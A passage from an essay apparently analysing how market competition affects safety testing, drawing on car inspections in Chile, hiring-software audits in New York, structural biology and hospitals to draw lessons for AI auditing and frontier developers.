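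Other cases do not fit. Car owners can tell when a garage is lenient, and they go back for that reason. Protein structures have public quality scores, yet scientists still rush because the credit goes to whoever finishes first. Chilean drivers have good reason to want working brakes, but competition weakened the safety test about as much as the emissions test, so they apparently preferred an immediate pass to a warning they might have needed.

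So making safety visible helps only if buyers want it and a slower firm can still win their business. This is close to the economic models' predictions. But with seven markets and several conditions, some combination of conditions will always fit, so the pattern could easily mislead us. A proper test would be to publish safety results in some randomly chosen markets and not in others, then see where competition improved safety.

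Evidence from these industries also does not generally support the idea that competition hurts lower-risk products most. In New York the damage was concentrated where the rule left more room to cheat, and in structural biology it was concentrated where the reward was biggest. Lower-risk AI products leave room to cheat if their tier requires little checking, and frontier models offer the biggest rewards.

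### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson is that auditors may become lenient when the companies they check can choose them. Under New York City's hiring law, employers hire the auditors who check their software, and the companies in the White House accord are to hire their own auditors too. An auditor known to be strict may lose clients to a lenient one, just as a strict garage does. Governments often want more AI auditors because there are too few, but the evidence from Chile suggests that a second auditor could make the first less honest if clients can choose between them. A regulator could avoid this by assigning an auditor to each company and paying the auditor from a common fund.

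Giving all the work to one auditor would be riskier for AI than for cars. Car inspection is a standard procedure that competent stations carry out in much the same way. AI testers are still inventing their methods, so a second team may find a danger that the first one missed. Assigning several auditors in turn would keep that chance of catching missed dangers without letting the company choose its own auditor.

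The hospital and software patch examples are the better guide for the shop's chatbot. They suggest competition will encourage prompt fixes, but may also lead the shop to make replies faster and less accurate, since customers cannot judge accuracy. Publishing error rates could help because customers want correct answers.

Publishing fairness results for the ranking tool might have less effect because, unlike patients protecting their own lives by picking a better hospital, employers who pick a fairer tool mostly protect applicants they will never meet. Employers would need another reason to care, such as liability for discrimination.

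Frontier developers most resemble the structural biologists, because in both fields the biggest prizes attract the most rivals and reward finishing first. The publicly funded teams did more careful work on promising proteins because their funders rewarded something other than finishing first, and no frontier developer has comparable incentives. The biologists could also fix their mistakes by repeating an experiment. An AI developer can often correct a model within days, but by then the model may have answered millions of questions, and the correction cannot reverse harm already done, such as a cyberattack.

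These effect sizes do not transfer to AI. A ten-point rise in Chilean pass rates applies to old cars taking a fixed test in a town with one inspector, and it cannot be converted into hours of AI testing. Like the original, an AI version of the Chilean study would need a standard test, a record of every result, and a date on which some firms gained a competitor and others did not.
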